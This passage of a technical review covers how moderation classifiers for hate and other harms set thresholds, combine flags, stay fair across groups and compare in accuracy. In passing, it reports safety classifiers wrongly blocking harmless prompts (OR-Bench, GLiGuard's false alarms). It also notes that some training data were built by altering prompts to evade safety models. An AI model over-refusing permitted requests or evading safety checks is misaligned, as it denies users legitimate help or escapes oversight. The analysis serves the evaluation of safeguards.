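An operator can derive a threshold from how bad it considers each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a prompt violates the policy. Blocking the prompt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Passing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Blocking becomes the cheaper choice when p reaches

cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss).

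Ling and Sheng (2008) set out this derivation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. If an operator thinks missing a hateful threat is nine times as bad as blocking an acceptable prompt, its threshold for hateful threats should be 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. If the operator of a game for adults thinks a false alarm over violent dialogue is four times as bad as a miss, its threshold for violence should be 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two errors, so the operator doesn't have to give either one an absolute value.

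A threshold of 0.1 means blocking many prompts that are probably acceptable. Elkan defends this kind of decision with the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. But the bank bears the loss from fraud and risks annoying its customer, so it has reasons to care about both errors. An operator that wrongly blocks a question about Catholic history may never hear about it, and could easily set the cost of false positives too low.

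The right threshold depends on the system's response as much as on the category. A mistaken helpline banner does a user far less harm than a mistaken block, so one self-harm score may need two thresholds, a low one for showing the banner and a higher one for withholding an answer.

Separate thresholds can also miss a prompt that is slightly suspicious in several ways. Suppose hate and violence both have a threshold of 0.1, based on the nine-to-one ratio, and a prompt has a probability of 0.08 for each. Neither probability reaches its threshold. But if the harms add up, the expected loss from passing the prompt is 9 × 0.08 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.44, while the loss from wrongly blocking it is at most 1, so the operator should block it. Multiplying each probability by the loss from that harm and adding the results would catch such prompts, but this requires better probabilities than most classifiers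 provide.

When the probabilities are unreliable, Ling and Sheng recommend trying different thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total error, weighting each kind of error by how bad it is. This works as long as the classifier ranks the prompts well. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that scores risk from 0 to 100. An operator can use preset thresholds of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, or search for the threshold that gives the best F1 on a small labelled set. But F1 doesn't take account of how bad the operator considers each kind of error, so someone who considers misses nine times as bad as false alarms should search for the lowest weighted error instead.

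Under the any-flag rule, the operator should tune the thresholds together, because false alarms from every category count toward the same limit. Son and colleagues tested this on nine categories of Korean hate speech by setting a target precision and comparing how much harmful content each method caught.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 for all categories | 91% | Target not reached |
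| Thresholds chosen one category at a time | 67% | 49% |
| Thresholds tuned together (best setting) | 94% | 85% |
| Single model trained for the whole policy | 91% | 87% |

Tuning the thresholds together took a few seconds and performed nearly as well as the specially trained model, or better. But the researchers seem to have tuned and measured the thresholds on the same data, which would inflate the tuned methods' results. All nine categories were also kinds of hate speech, so the experiment didn't test combining hate classifiers with classifiers for self-harm or sexual content. A second test used ten categories and 23,596 moderation decisions from Azar, a live video app. At 98.5% precision, the tuned thresholds caught 6.5% more harmful content than thresholds set by the company's experts.

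This tuning requires many more labels when a category is rare. At a rate of 0.03%, an operator would have to label about 330,000 random prompts to find 100 hateful threats. Markov and colleagues reduced the work by labelling texts to which their current model gave high or uncertain scores, along with some random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of that selection, so about 15,000 labels would yield 100 examples. But the selection contains far more violations than ordinary traffic does, so precision measured on it without correction would be much higher than precision in actual use.

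### Priority rules

Thresholds determine which flags a prompt gets. If different flags lead to different responses, such as a block for hate, a helpline for self-harm and a warning for profanity, the service also needs a rule for prompts with more than one flag. It doesn't need this rule if every flag leads to the same block.

One option is to let the most severe category flagged determine the decision. The operator then has to rank the categories, because providers grade severity only within each category. For example, level 4 for hate on Microsoft's scale is not necessarily as serious as level 4 for self-harm. Using the highest score instead of a ranking is no more objective, since a score may be highest only because its classifier is poorly calibrated.

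Another option is to check for exemptions first. The service checks whether the prompt is acceptable, for instance as a history question or a quotation of abuse in order to criticize it, and looks for violations only if it finds no exemption. In the table of one million prompts, the hate flag was correct 13% of the time. If an exemption check cleared 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly cleared 5% of the real hate, precision would rise to 42%. However, prompts cleared this way skip the later checks, so any hate cleared by mistake gets through, however extreme. Users can exploit this by presenting a request for racist abuse as research for a history lesson.

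Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, published a hate policy that combines the two options. Willner used to lead trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti led the civic integrity team at Facebook. They wrote the policy for a policy-reading model, which works through it in this order:

1. Decide whether the text is non-hateful, meaning that it doesn't mention a protected group or characteristic, or mentions one only in neutral or positive terms. If so, apply that label and stop.
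2. Otherwise, apply the most severe label that fits. From most to least severe, the labels are hate crime text, which plans illegal acts against a protected group, dehumanizing text, and contextualized text, which includes hateful language but explains a situation that isn't hateful in itself.

The question "Why did English law once bar Catholics from public office?" stops at the first step. The message "Catholics are vermin, so help me plan how to drive them off our street" goes on to the second step, where it fits two labels and gets the more severe one, hate crime text. A teacher's message that quotes a slur to explain its history gets the mildest hate label, but Markov and colleagues' rules treat this kind of quoted hate speech as acceptable.

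The example policy has a gap. The remark "Catholics are all stupid" fits none of its four labels. It is negative, so the non-hateful label doesn't apply, but it doesn't involve planning a crime or treat Catholics as less than human, and no context explains it. The model would have to pick a label anyway, and the operator couldn't predict which. An operator that puts an exemption first should therefore check that every input outside the exemption fits one of the other labels.

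When a model classifies content by reading a written policy, the order of the text can act as a priority rule even if nobody intended one. Willner and Chakrabarti compare the sections of a policy to a series of sieves, because content that matches one definition tends not to reach the next. They advise putting common categories first, moving a category up if mistakes in it are especially serious, and placing a narrow category before a broader one that contains it. This advice comes from their own trials, for which they give no figures. It also predates OpenAI's models trained specifically to read policies, which may depend less on order.

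A third option is to assign each category its own action. The service carries out the action for each flagged category, as long as the actions are compatible. For example, it can show a helpline and withhold an abusive text, but it can't both answer a question and refuse to answer it.

The choice matters most when one category calls for a block and another for support. Suppose a user writes, "Deaf people like me are a burden on everyone, and I don't want to be alive any more." The classifiers give 0.81 for hate, because the message demeans deaf people, and 0.77 for self-harm. If hate has priority, or if the highest score wins, the service blocks the message and may tell someone in crisis that they have broken the rules. If self-harm has priority, the service offers support. The gap of 0.04 between the scores is a poor basis for this decision, because it is much smaller than the calibration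 errors that Liu and colleagues measured. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, a reply to such a message is inappropriate if it doesn't link to appropriate health resources, even if it is supportive.

Always putting self-harm first doesn't work either. "Write a post urging deaf people to end their lives" may get the same two flags with similar scores, and the service should refuse to write it. The messages differ in whether the user is talking about their own life or attacking others, and neither flag records that. A separate category for a user's own suicidal intent would solve most of the problem. Without one, the safest course is to withhold any abusive text, show the helpline and leave out the accusation.

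### Recording only the winning category

A priority rule selects one response, but the operator can keep the other flags. Some operators discard them when counting violations. *Content actioned*, Meta's explanation of its moderation statistics for Facebook and Instagram, says that the company attributes a post that breaks several rules to one primary violation, typically the most severe, to avoid counting the post twice.

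Recording only the highest-ranked category also makes each category's count depend on the ranking. Suppose a service flags 300 prompts as hate in a month, and 120 of them also as violence. If violence ranks higher, the service records 180 prompts as hate. If the operator later ranks hate first, it records 300, an apparent rise of 67% without any change in what users wrote. Someone comparing the records with correct labels might also conclude that the hate classifier missed 120 prompts that it actually caught.

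The lost flags matter again when the operator adjusts its thresholds. If it decides to tolerate more violent language, it can't tell from the records which of the 120 prompts it would still block as hate. It also can't see which categories tend to occur together, or check for contradictions, such as a flag for hateful threats without one for hate.

Keeping every score, and the thresholds and priority rule in force at the time, avoids these problems. The operator can still count each prompt once in its overall total and publish a separate count for every category, with a note that the categories overlap. The main objection to fuller records is privacy. A log that links users to self-harm scores and to remarks about their religion or disability would do serious damage if it leaked, so the operator should limit who can see it and how long it is kept.

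## Theory: how fair classifiers can form an unfair filter

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that classifiers can each be fair and still combine into an unfair system. It includes results on fairness to individuals and to groups. So even if an operator tests its hate classifier and its violence classifier separately and finds that each treats every group alike, the whole filter may not.

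### Fairness to individuals

Individual fairness requires that similar cases have similar chances of each outcome. Someone first has to rate how different any two cases are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is individually fair if any two cases' chances of a positive result never differ by more than that rating. If two students differ by 0.1 in academic ability, their chances of admission to a fair college may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

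Dwork and Ilvento illustrate how separate decisions combine with college admissions, where a student needs only one offer. The chance of at least one offer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… if the colleges decide independently and admit the student with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. OR fairness requires the gap between two students' chances of at least one offer to be no larger than the distance between them. The any-flag rule works the same way, with an unwelcome flag in place of an offer.

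Individually fair classifiers can fail this test when people face different sets of classifiers. The proof applied to prompts runs as follows:

1. Take two prompts at a distance of 0.05 and a classifier that uses the whole allowance, flagging one with probability 0.10 and the other with probability 0.15.
2. Check the first prompt once and the second prompt twice, using independent copies of the classifier.
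3. The first prompt's chance of a flag is still 0.10, but the second's is now 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28.
4. The gap has grown from 0.05 to about 0.18, so the combination is unfair although each classifier is fair.

Fair classifiers could form an unfair filter on a service that sends a prompt to a specialist hate model only if the prompt mentions a protected group. An innocent question about deaf people would then go through one more classifier than the same question about chess players, so it would have one more chance of being wrongly flagged.

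Running the same checks on every prompt doesn't guarantee fairness either. If each of two independent classifiers flags one prompt with probability p and another with probability q, the gap between the prompts' chances of being flagged at least once is (p − q)(2 − p − q). This is larger than the original gap whenever p and q add up to less than 1, as they should for acceptable prompts. Chances of 1% and 3% become 2.0% and 5.9% with two classifiers, and 3.9% and 11.5% with four. Dwork and Ilvento also found a condition under which adding a fair classifier is safe, but it requires every prompt to have at least a 50% chance of being flagged, which would make the filter useless for acceptable prompts.

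These theorems prove that some fair classifiers form an unfair filter when combined, but they don't show how common the problem is. They also assume that classifiers decide partly at random, whereas most input classifiers give the same prompt the same score every time. With a fixed threshold, even a single classifier violates individual fairness when two nearly identical prompts fall on opposite sides of it. An operator would also have to decide how similar any two prompts are, which Dwork and Ilvento consider the main practical obstacle to using individual fairness.

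Priority rules can also be unfair to individuals. Suppose hate outranks self-harm, and two users write equally worrying messages that each have an 80% chance of a self-harm flag. One user mentions being deaf, in words that give the message a 50% chance of a hate flag, while the other's message has a 5% chance. If the flags are independent, the first user has a 40% chance of seeing the helpline (0.5 × 0.8) and the second has a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.8). Dwork and Ilvento proved that no way of breaking ties prevents this for every pair of fair classifiers.

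Dwork and Ilvento's general remedy is to pick one category at random and run only its classifier. This is fair, but a service with two equally likely categories would miss at least half of the prompts that break only one rule. Removing the conflict is better. When a free school breakfast clashes with a class, they suggest a bagged breakfast that students can take with them. A moderation service can likewise show the helpline whatever else it does.

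### Fairness to groups

Group fairness compares averages, so it needs no measure of distance between prompts. Applied to false positives, it requires acceptable prompts about different groups to be wrongly flagged at the same rate. A prompt's group is the one it mentions, which may not be the user's own.

In an example with invented numbers, a filter receives 1,000 acceptable prompts about group A and 1,000 about group B. The hate and violence classifiers each wrongly flag 4% of the prompts about each group.

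| Acceptable prompts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged as hate | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged as violence | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged as both | 40 | 0 |
| Blocked under the any-flag rule | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |

Both classifiers pass a fairness test, yet the filter blocks twice as many acceptable prompts about group B as about group A. The false alarms for group A might all be questions about massacres, which both classifiers flag because they contain the group's name and violent words. For group B, the hate classifier might flag discussions of slurs while the violence classifier flags reports about boxers, so the filter blocks both sets of prompts.

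The combined rate is the hate classifier's rate plus the violence classifier's rate, minus the rate at which both flag the same prompt. Dwork and Ilvento's condition follows from this. If two classifiers each have equal rates across groups, the any-flag rule has equal rates only if the rate at which both classifiers flag the same prompt is also equal across groups.

Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose the hate classifier wrongly flags 6% of acceptable prompts about group A and 2% of those about group B, the violence classifier does the reverse, and no prompt gets both flags. The filter then blocks 8% of acceptable prompts about each group. An auditor who tested only the hate classifier would report a threefold disparity that doesn't exist in the blocking decisions. But if an operator switches off the violence classifier, the filter blocks 6% for group A and 2% for group B. And if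 only hate flags count towards suspending an account, acceptable prompts about group A are wrongly counted at three times the rate of those about group B.

Fairness to individuals and fairness to groups can also move in opposite directions. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of the other group has a 50% chance and half is certain to be accepted. Both groups average 75%. After two independent applications, the average chances of at least one acceptance are 93.75% and 87.5%, so the gap between the groups has grown, although the gap between any two individuals has not.

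A more optimistic result comes from recommender systems, which often multiply several scores to rank items. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) agreed that fair components can produce an unfair ranking. But on several datasets, including one from a large working system, they found that making every component fairer achieved most of the overall fairness they wanted, though improving just one wasn't enough. The any-flag rule doesn't multiply scores, so this is only a reason to hope that the worst cases are uncommon in moderation.

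### Why the error rates can't all match

Even a single classifier can't perform equally well for two groups on every measure if prompts about one group contain violating content more often than prompts about the other. Suppose a service receives 2,000 prompts about each group, and 20% of those about group A and 5% of those about group B are hateful. The hate classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate for both groups.

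| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful prompts | 400 | 100 |
| Caught | 320 | 80 |
| Acceptable prompts wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 80% | 46% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable for group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that holds for any classifier. If v is the share of violating prompts,

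false-positive rate = (v ÷ (1 − v)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × recall.

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different values of v, their false-positive rates must differ, unless precision is perfect. To reach 80% precision at its current recall, group B would need a false-positive rate of about 1.05%, roughly a fifth of group A's.

Chouldechova was studying a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

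*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. It required scores to be calibrated within each group, so that 60% of prompts scored 0.6 are violations whichever group they mention. It also required acceptable prompts to have the same average score in both groups, and required the same of violating prompts. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal rates of violations or the classifier predicts perfectly. A calibrated score can still produce equal error rates at one threshold, but its flags will then be less precise for one group, by Chouldechova's equation.

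Approximate fairness is easier to achieve. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, approximately met several such conditions at once on standard datasets about reoffending and income. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a classifier can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or its predictions are nearly perfect. The share of hateful prompts may vary far more between groups than the reoffending rate did in Chouldechova's data.

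An operator therefore has to choose which measure to equalise. If a flag only blocks a prompt, the false-positive rate is a sensible choice, since it is the chance that an acceptable prompt gets blocked. If flags lead to suspensions, precision matters too. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in false-positive rates doesn't by itself prove that the classifier is defective. If acceptable prompts about one group are more often borderline, even the most accurate possible probabilities will produce a higher false-positive rate for that group.

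### Thresholds by category and by group

Changing the threshold for a category changes the error rates for every group. Suppose a hate threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags 10% of acceptable prompts about group A and 2% of those about group B. Raising it to 0.7 would prevent many of the wrong flags for group A, but it would also let through more attacks on group B, even though acceptable prompts about group B were rarely flagged.

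Setting a separate threshold for each group mentioned can be more precise. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed how to choose such thresholds without retraining the classifier. If scores for prompts about group A are simply 0.2 too high, a threshold of 0.7 for that group and 0.5 for group B removes the bias completely. If the classifier is instead bad at telling attacks on group A from innocent remarks, raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but lets many attacks through, and only a better classifier solves that problem.

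A fixed threshold for each group is enough to equalise one error rate, but equalising both usually requires some random decisions. Under Hardt and colleagues' method, the system might always flag prompts about a group that score above 0.7, never flag those below 0.5, and flag the rest at random with a set probability. The same prompt could then be allowed once and flagged the next time. The resulting system also can't perform better than the classifier does on the group it handles worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to improve the classifier for that group, but until someone does, the other groups get worse moderation than the classifier could provide.

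The method also assumes that each item's group is known. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines this assumption. A service would have to detect the group from the text, which is difficult with coded language, and decide which threshold applies to a prompt about both Muslims and Jews. Group thresholds can also be too broad. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), 8 of one model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, so raising the threshold for every prompt about Black people would be a poor fix.

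The main objection to group thresholds is that they treat the same sentence differently depending on whom it mentions. The thresholds above block an insult that scores 0.6 if it is about group B and allow it if it is about group A. Facebook faced a version of this objection. *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reported that the company was abandoning "race-blind" practices that had led it to remove slurs against white users more vigilantly while deleting harmless posts by people of colour. According to The Independent, the first change gave attacks on white people, men and Americans a lower priority, and Facebook deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day. But the company's leaders rejected part of a broader plan, and *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (Axios, 2021) cites their fear that it would "tilt the scales" in favour of some vulnerable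 groups.

The existing system already detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that, in general, using miscalibrated scores is equivalent to setting the wrong thresholds. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of hate for one group and 30% for another, a single threshold applies a different standard of evidence to each group. Separate thresholds, or recalibrated scores with a single threshold, would remove that difference.

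The objection is stronger when the scores are already calibrated. Separate thresholds then block prompts about one group on weaker evidence, which needs a justification such as a difference in harm. For example, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. Under the cost formula for thresholds, greater harm from a miss justifies a lower threshold. But an operator who relies on this justification has to rank the harm of insults to different groups, and Facebook's experience suggests that any ranking will be contentious.

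### Testing the final decision

An operator should therefore measure error rates by group for each category and for the final decision, using the same prompts. The operator should also record the overlap between flags, because it explains how equal category rates can lead to unequal blocking. A standard significance test needs roughly 550 acceptable prompts about each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 8% in the illustration.

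Small samples can make the final decision the hardest part of a system to test. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and compared its errors by language. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 acceptable clips whose language the software couldn't identify, and 4 of 46 in English. With so few clips, this gap of 8 percentage points could easily be chance. The researchers could test an earlier stage on far more clips, and there they found a statistically significant difference. The system read only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's text, and this limit cut off more of the Vietnamese clips than of the English ones.

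Rates can also be equal across the groups an operator tests but differ between subgroups. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer whose job adverts reach too few women because sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. The employer bids more for women in general and reaches equal numbers of women and men, but the extra adverts go to women without young children. A moderation team could make the same mistake if it raises its hate threshold for prompts about Muslims until the average false-alarm rate looks right, but most of the remaining false alarms are on prompts about Muslim women.

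## Experiments with trained classifiers: separate outputs, shared models and a single verdict

A rule for combining scores can't make up for poor scores, and the quality of the scores depends partly on how the developer trained the classifiers. Training one model on several categories can make it better or worse at detecting each of them. Developers have tested many classifiers that score hate and other harms separately, but few of their experiments change only the design.

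### OpenAI's eight output heads

OpenAI's 2022 classifier was one shared model with eight output heads, each a small separate network. Markov and colleagues took a small GPT model already trained to predict text and replaced its last layer with the heads. Five heads scored sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three scored sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

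The alternative was a single network that produced all eight scores. Markov and colleagues say that separate heads were better at avoiding interference between categories. The heads also needed fewer parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Markov and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, so it is unclear how large the benefit was or whether it extended to hate. Both versions used the same large underlying model, so the test didn't cover fully separate classifiers.

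They do give the finished classifier's AUPRC for each category, with Jigsaw's Perspective API for comparison:

| Category | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.871 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | No such category |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.691 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | No such category |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.520 |
| Hateful threats | 0.727 | No such category |
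| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.390 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | No such category |

These results favour OpenAI because its own policy determined the correct labels. The two services' categories for sexual content and harassment also match only roughly. On comments labelled under Jigsaw's definitions, Perspective did better in four of five categories, and OpenAI was slightly ahead in the fifth, identity-based hate.

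Training data had a much clearer effect than the design of the heads. When the researchers added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic to their public and synthetic data, AUPRC on that traffic rose from 0.551 to 0.843 for hate and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm.

### Interference between categories

A model learns by making small changes to its parameters after each batch of examples. When categories share a model, examples of hate also change the parameters that the model uses to recognise violence. A hate classifier has to identify whom a sentence attacks, whereas a violence classifier mostly does not need to. If examples from the two categories change the same parameter in opposite directions, its final value may be a compromise that works well for neither category.

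The same problem occurs when one model predicts several properties of a metal. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists unequal amounts of data as another cause, because the task with the most examples dominates the training. That is a risk for rare categories such as hateful threats. But sharing a model can also help a rare category, since a model trained on many ordinary threats needs fewer examples to learn to recognize hateful ones.

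Separate heads remove this competition only from the last layers. Separate models remove it entirely, but they take more computation and can't learn from each other's examples.

A change to the shared part of a model can affect categories differently. In another OpenAI experiment, Markov and colleagues trained a model to represent public texts and OpenAI's traffic similarly. With public and synthetic training data, this method raised AUPRC from 0.086 to 0.296 for self-harm and from 0.093 to 0.507 for graphic violence, but lowered it from 0.551 to 0.476 for hate. With a separate model for each category, OpenAI could have used the method only for the categories it improved.

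*Calling the Bluff* (2026) measured a larger loss in a classifier for harmful chat messages. A simple layer on top of an unchanged language model judged only severity and was right 92% of the time. When the researchers trained the whole model to judge both severity and the type of harm, accuracy on severity fell to 82%. They blame the conflict between the two tasks and suggest a separate model for severity, which would double the number of parameters. However, the joint training also changed the language model itself, so a fairer test would compare it with a second full model trained on severity alone. The experiment also doesn't measure how much less accurate hate detection becomes when the same model has to detect violence.

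### LionGuard 2: six categories and an overall verdict

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe a classifier that GovTech built for Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Government services use it to check prompts and answers. It works in four steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI converts the text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. This model is frozen, which means that GovTech's training doesn't change it.
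2. Two small layers, shared by all categories, process the numbers.
3. Six heads score hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct.
4. A seventh head judges whether the text as a whole is safe or unsafe.

Freezing the embedding model confines any interference to the two small shared layers. It also lets GovTech retrain the classifier in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

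Hate, sexual content, self-harm and misconduct each have two levels of severity. For hate, level 1 covers stereotypes and demeaning remarks, such as "Catholics are all stupid", and level 2 covers calls for action against a group, such as "Drive the Catholics off our street". The hate head gives one probability that the text reaches at least level 1 and another that it reaches level 2, and the second can never be higher than the first. If both levels use the same threshold, the classifier can't flag a text for level 2 without also flagging it for level 1, whereas independent heads could. This is a sensible design, but Tan and colleagues report no level 2 hate score for LionGuard 2, so its benefit for hate is untested.

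The boundary between hate and insults follows Singapore's rules. The language models that labelled the training texts were told to look first for an attack on one of eight protected characteristics and to choose "insults" only if they found none. The list includes age, disability and marital status but not sexual orientation, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult. An operator in another country who relied on the hate score alone would miss such abuse even if the classifier worked perfectly.

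Tan and colleagues say that adding the safe/unsafe head consistently raised overall F1, but they don't say by how much. Across 43,075 test texts, only the safe/unsafe head flagged 4.2%, and only a category head flagged 0.7%. On RabakBench, a test set of Singaporean texts, these two kinds of disagreement totalled 10.6%.

The overall verdict would let through about 300 texts (0.7%) despite a flagged category, so the researchers are too generous when they call these mismatches conservative and say that no harmful text escapes moderation. The other mismatches, about 1,800 texts, are awkward for a service with several responses. Its operators would know that a text was unsafe but could not tell from the verdict whether to show a helpline, give a warning or block a hateful request.

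The overall verdict was also much more accurate than the individual categories. These are F1 scores on RabakBench, with the overall row for texts in Singlish, Singapore's mixed form of English:

| | LionGuard 2 | AWS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 88.1% | 69.6% | 64.0% |
| Hate, level 1 | 72.6% | 71.2% | 43.0% |
| Insults | 56.1% | 29.8% | 50.5% |
| Violence | 40.0% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
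| Self-harm, level 1 | 58.9% | 27.2% | 61.4% |

LionGuard 2 leads AWS by more than 18 percentage points overall but by only 1.4 on hate, and it is well behind both rivals on violence. Tan and colleagues give the range of category scores across all tested systems as 30 to 70%, although some scores fall outside it. On BeaverTails, a general English test set, LionGuard 2 scored 39.5% on hate and AWS scored 58.1%. A good overall F1 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can tell hate from other harms.

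In the overall comparison, Tan and colleagues also scored the systems by different rules. They applied the any-flag rule to the rival systems, with a threshold of 0.5, but used LionGuard 2's own safe/unsafe head, which was trained for this decision. The rivals therefore accumulated false alarms from every category. Under the any-flag rule, LionGuard 2's verdict would have changed for about one in ten RabakBench texts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. The researchers don't report its F1 under that rule.

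### Many labels in one pass

*GLiGuard* and *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describe classifiers that receive the category names along with the text, instead of having a separate head for each category. Both models appeared in May 2026 and were developed from software for finding names and other details in documents.

GLiGuard puts a marker before each label, such as "hate & discrimination", and processes all the labels and the prompt together. For each marker, it produces a set of numbers that reflects both the label and the prompt. One small network, shared by all labels, turns each set into a score. In a single pass, GLiGuard can classify a prompt as safe or unsafe, score 14 categories of harm and check for 11 ways of bypassing a language model's rules.

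Its developers at Fastino Labs trained it on WildGuardTrain, a public collection of prompts and answers that people had marked as safe or unsafe. They used GPT-4.1 to assign a single category to each unsafe text. A threat against families at a mosque might therefore be labeled only as violence, making it a negative example for hate. The model can flag several categories at once, but training on these labels made it less likely to.

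*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. The classifier, from the company Reflection, also produces 14 scores in one pass, but combines hate and harassment into one category. For each harmful text, the researchers treated at most one unrelated category as a negative and ignored any other category without a label. A text labelled as fraud therefore didn't teach the model that fraud is never an illegal activity. This precaution seems sound, but they didn't publish results for a version trained without it.

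#### Does adding the categories improve the verdict?

The GLiGuard paper compares several ways of reaching a verdict with the same trained model. Using only the safe/unsafe score, the model averaged an F1 of 87.0 out of 100 across five sets of prompts. The average rose to 87.7 when a flag in any harm category could also make the verdict unsafe, and GLiGuard adopted that rule.

| Test set | Safe/unsafe score alone | With harm categories |
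|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 |

Nearly all of the gain came from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier can't lose points there for false alarms. On the three sets that include acceptable prompts, the average fell from 82.0 to 80.6. The developers also chose the rule using the same sets they reported results on. For a service where most prompts are acceptable, this experiment is stronger evidence against adding the category flags than for adding them.

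Some of GLiGuard's false alarms were clearly unreasonable. It classified "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate and discrimination, and "Like a gun?" as violence. Its developers attribute such errors to the model relying on individual words without enough context.

Ovalle and colleagues found that recall rose modestly when a flag in any category counted. They applied one threshold to all 14 scores, set so that 5% of safe requests had at least one score high enough to be flagged. Counting a flag from any score caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while counting only the score for the correct category caught 75.3%. For hate and harassment, recall was 85.0% with all the scores and 83.2% with that category's own score. The difference was larger for sexual content, at 86.5% and 74.0%, because requests in that category overlap with sex crimes. However, a single category's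 score would also have raised fewer false alarms at the same threshold, and the paper gives no figure for this.

#### Accuracy and speed

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, and the six models its developers compared it with have between 7 and 27 billion. Its average F1 on prompts was 87.7, behind PolyGuard-Qwen at 89.4, Qwen3Guard at 88.7 and WildGuard at 88.0. The largest model, ShieldGemma, scored 69.6, so size alone doesn't determine accuracy.

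Opir has a much longer list of 996 labels, arranged in three levels. "Hate and discrimination" belongs to the broader "toxicity" group and splits into seven labels, including slurs, stereotypes and identity-based threats. Stepanov and Smechov had language models write 30 unsafe prompts for each entry in the list, then alter prompts to get past existing safety models. They also added harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, along with parts of the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard training sets. The full English version of the data has about 426,000 examples.

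In Stepanov and Smechov's results on 12 safety tests, the largest Opir model had an average macro F1 of 0.8045, slightly below the 0.8061 of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. They nonetheless claim in their conclusion that Opir had the highest average. Four of the 12 tests come from Aegis and WildGuard, and Opir was trained on part of the training sets from both. Without those four, Opir's average falls to 0.758 and Nemotron's to 0.789, though Opir remains second.

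Opir was less successful at naming the type of harm. It averaged 54% accuracy across 17 sets of category labels, compared with 40% for GLiGuard. On the hardest harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive caution, Opir scored 33% and GLiGuard 54%. Almost a thousand labels may be useful for sorting logs, but these results don't justify giving each label its own automatic response.

Both models are fast because they don't write their answer word by word. GLiGuard's developers reported that it classified a short text in 26 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version took 426, about 16 times as long. Stepanov and Smechov repeated the comparison with Qwen3Guard running on vLLM, software designed to run language models efficiently, and the ratio fell to about eight. On texts of 1,024 tokens (word pieces), GLiGuard still returned a result sooner, in 29 milliseconds against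 91, but Qwen3Guard processed more texts per second, 65 against 43. The smaller model therefore helps most when an operator checks short prompts while users wait, and it may offer no speed advantage for processing long texts in bulk.

### A small classifier with five categories

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) covers only one language, Polish, and five categories: hate, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The classifier comes in two versions, with 124 million and 443 million parameters. Both produce all five scores from a single final layer, without the small separate networks that OpenAI preferred.

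More than 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 texts, giving each seven or eight ratings on average. The researchers trained the model on the share of each text's raters who chose each category. If 66% considered a text hateful, the model's training target for hate was 0.66 instead of a simple yes. For testing, a text counted as hateful if at least 60% of its raters considered it hateful.

| Category | Share of texts | F1, smaller model | F1, larger model |
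|---|---|---|---|
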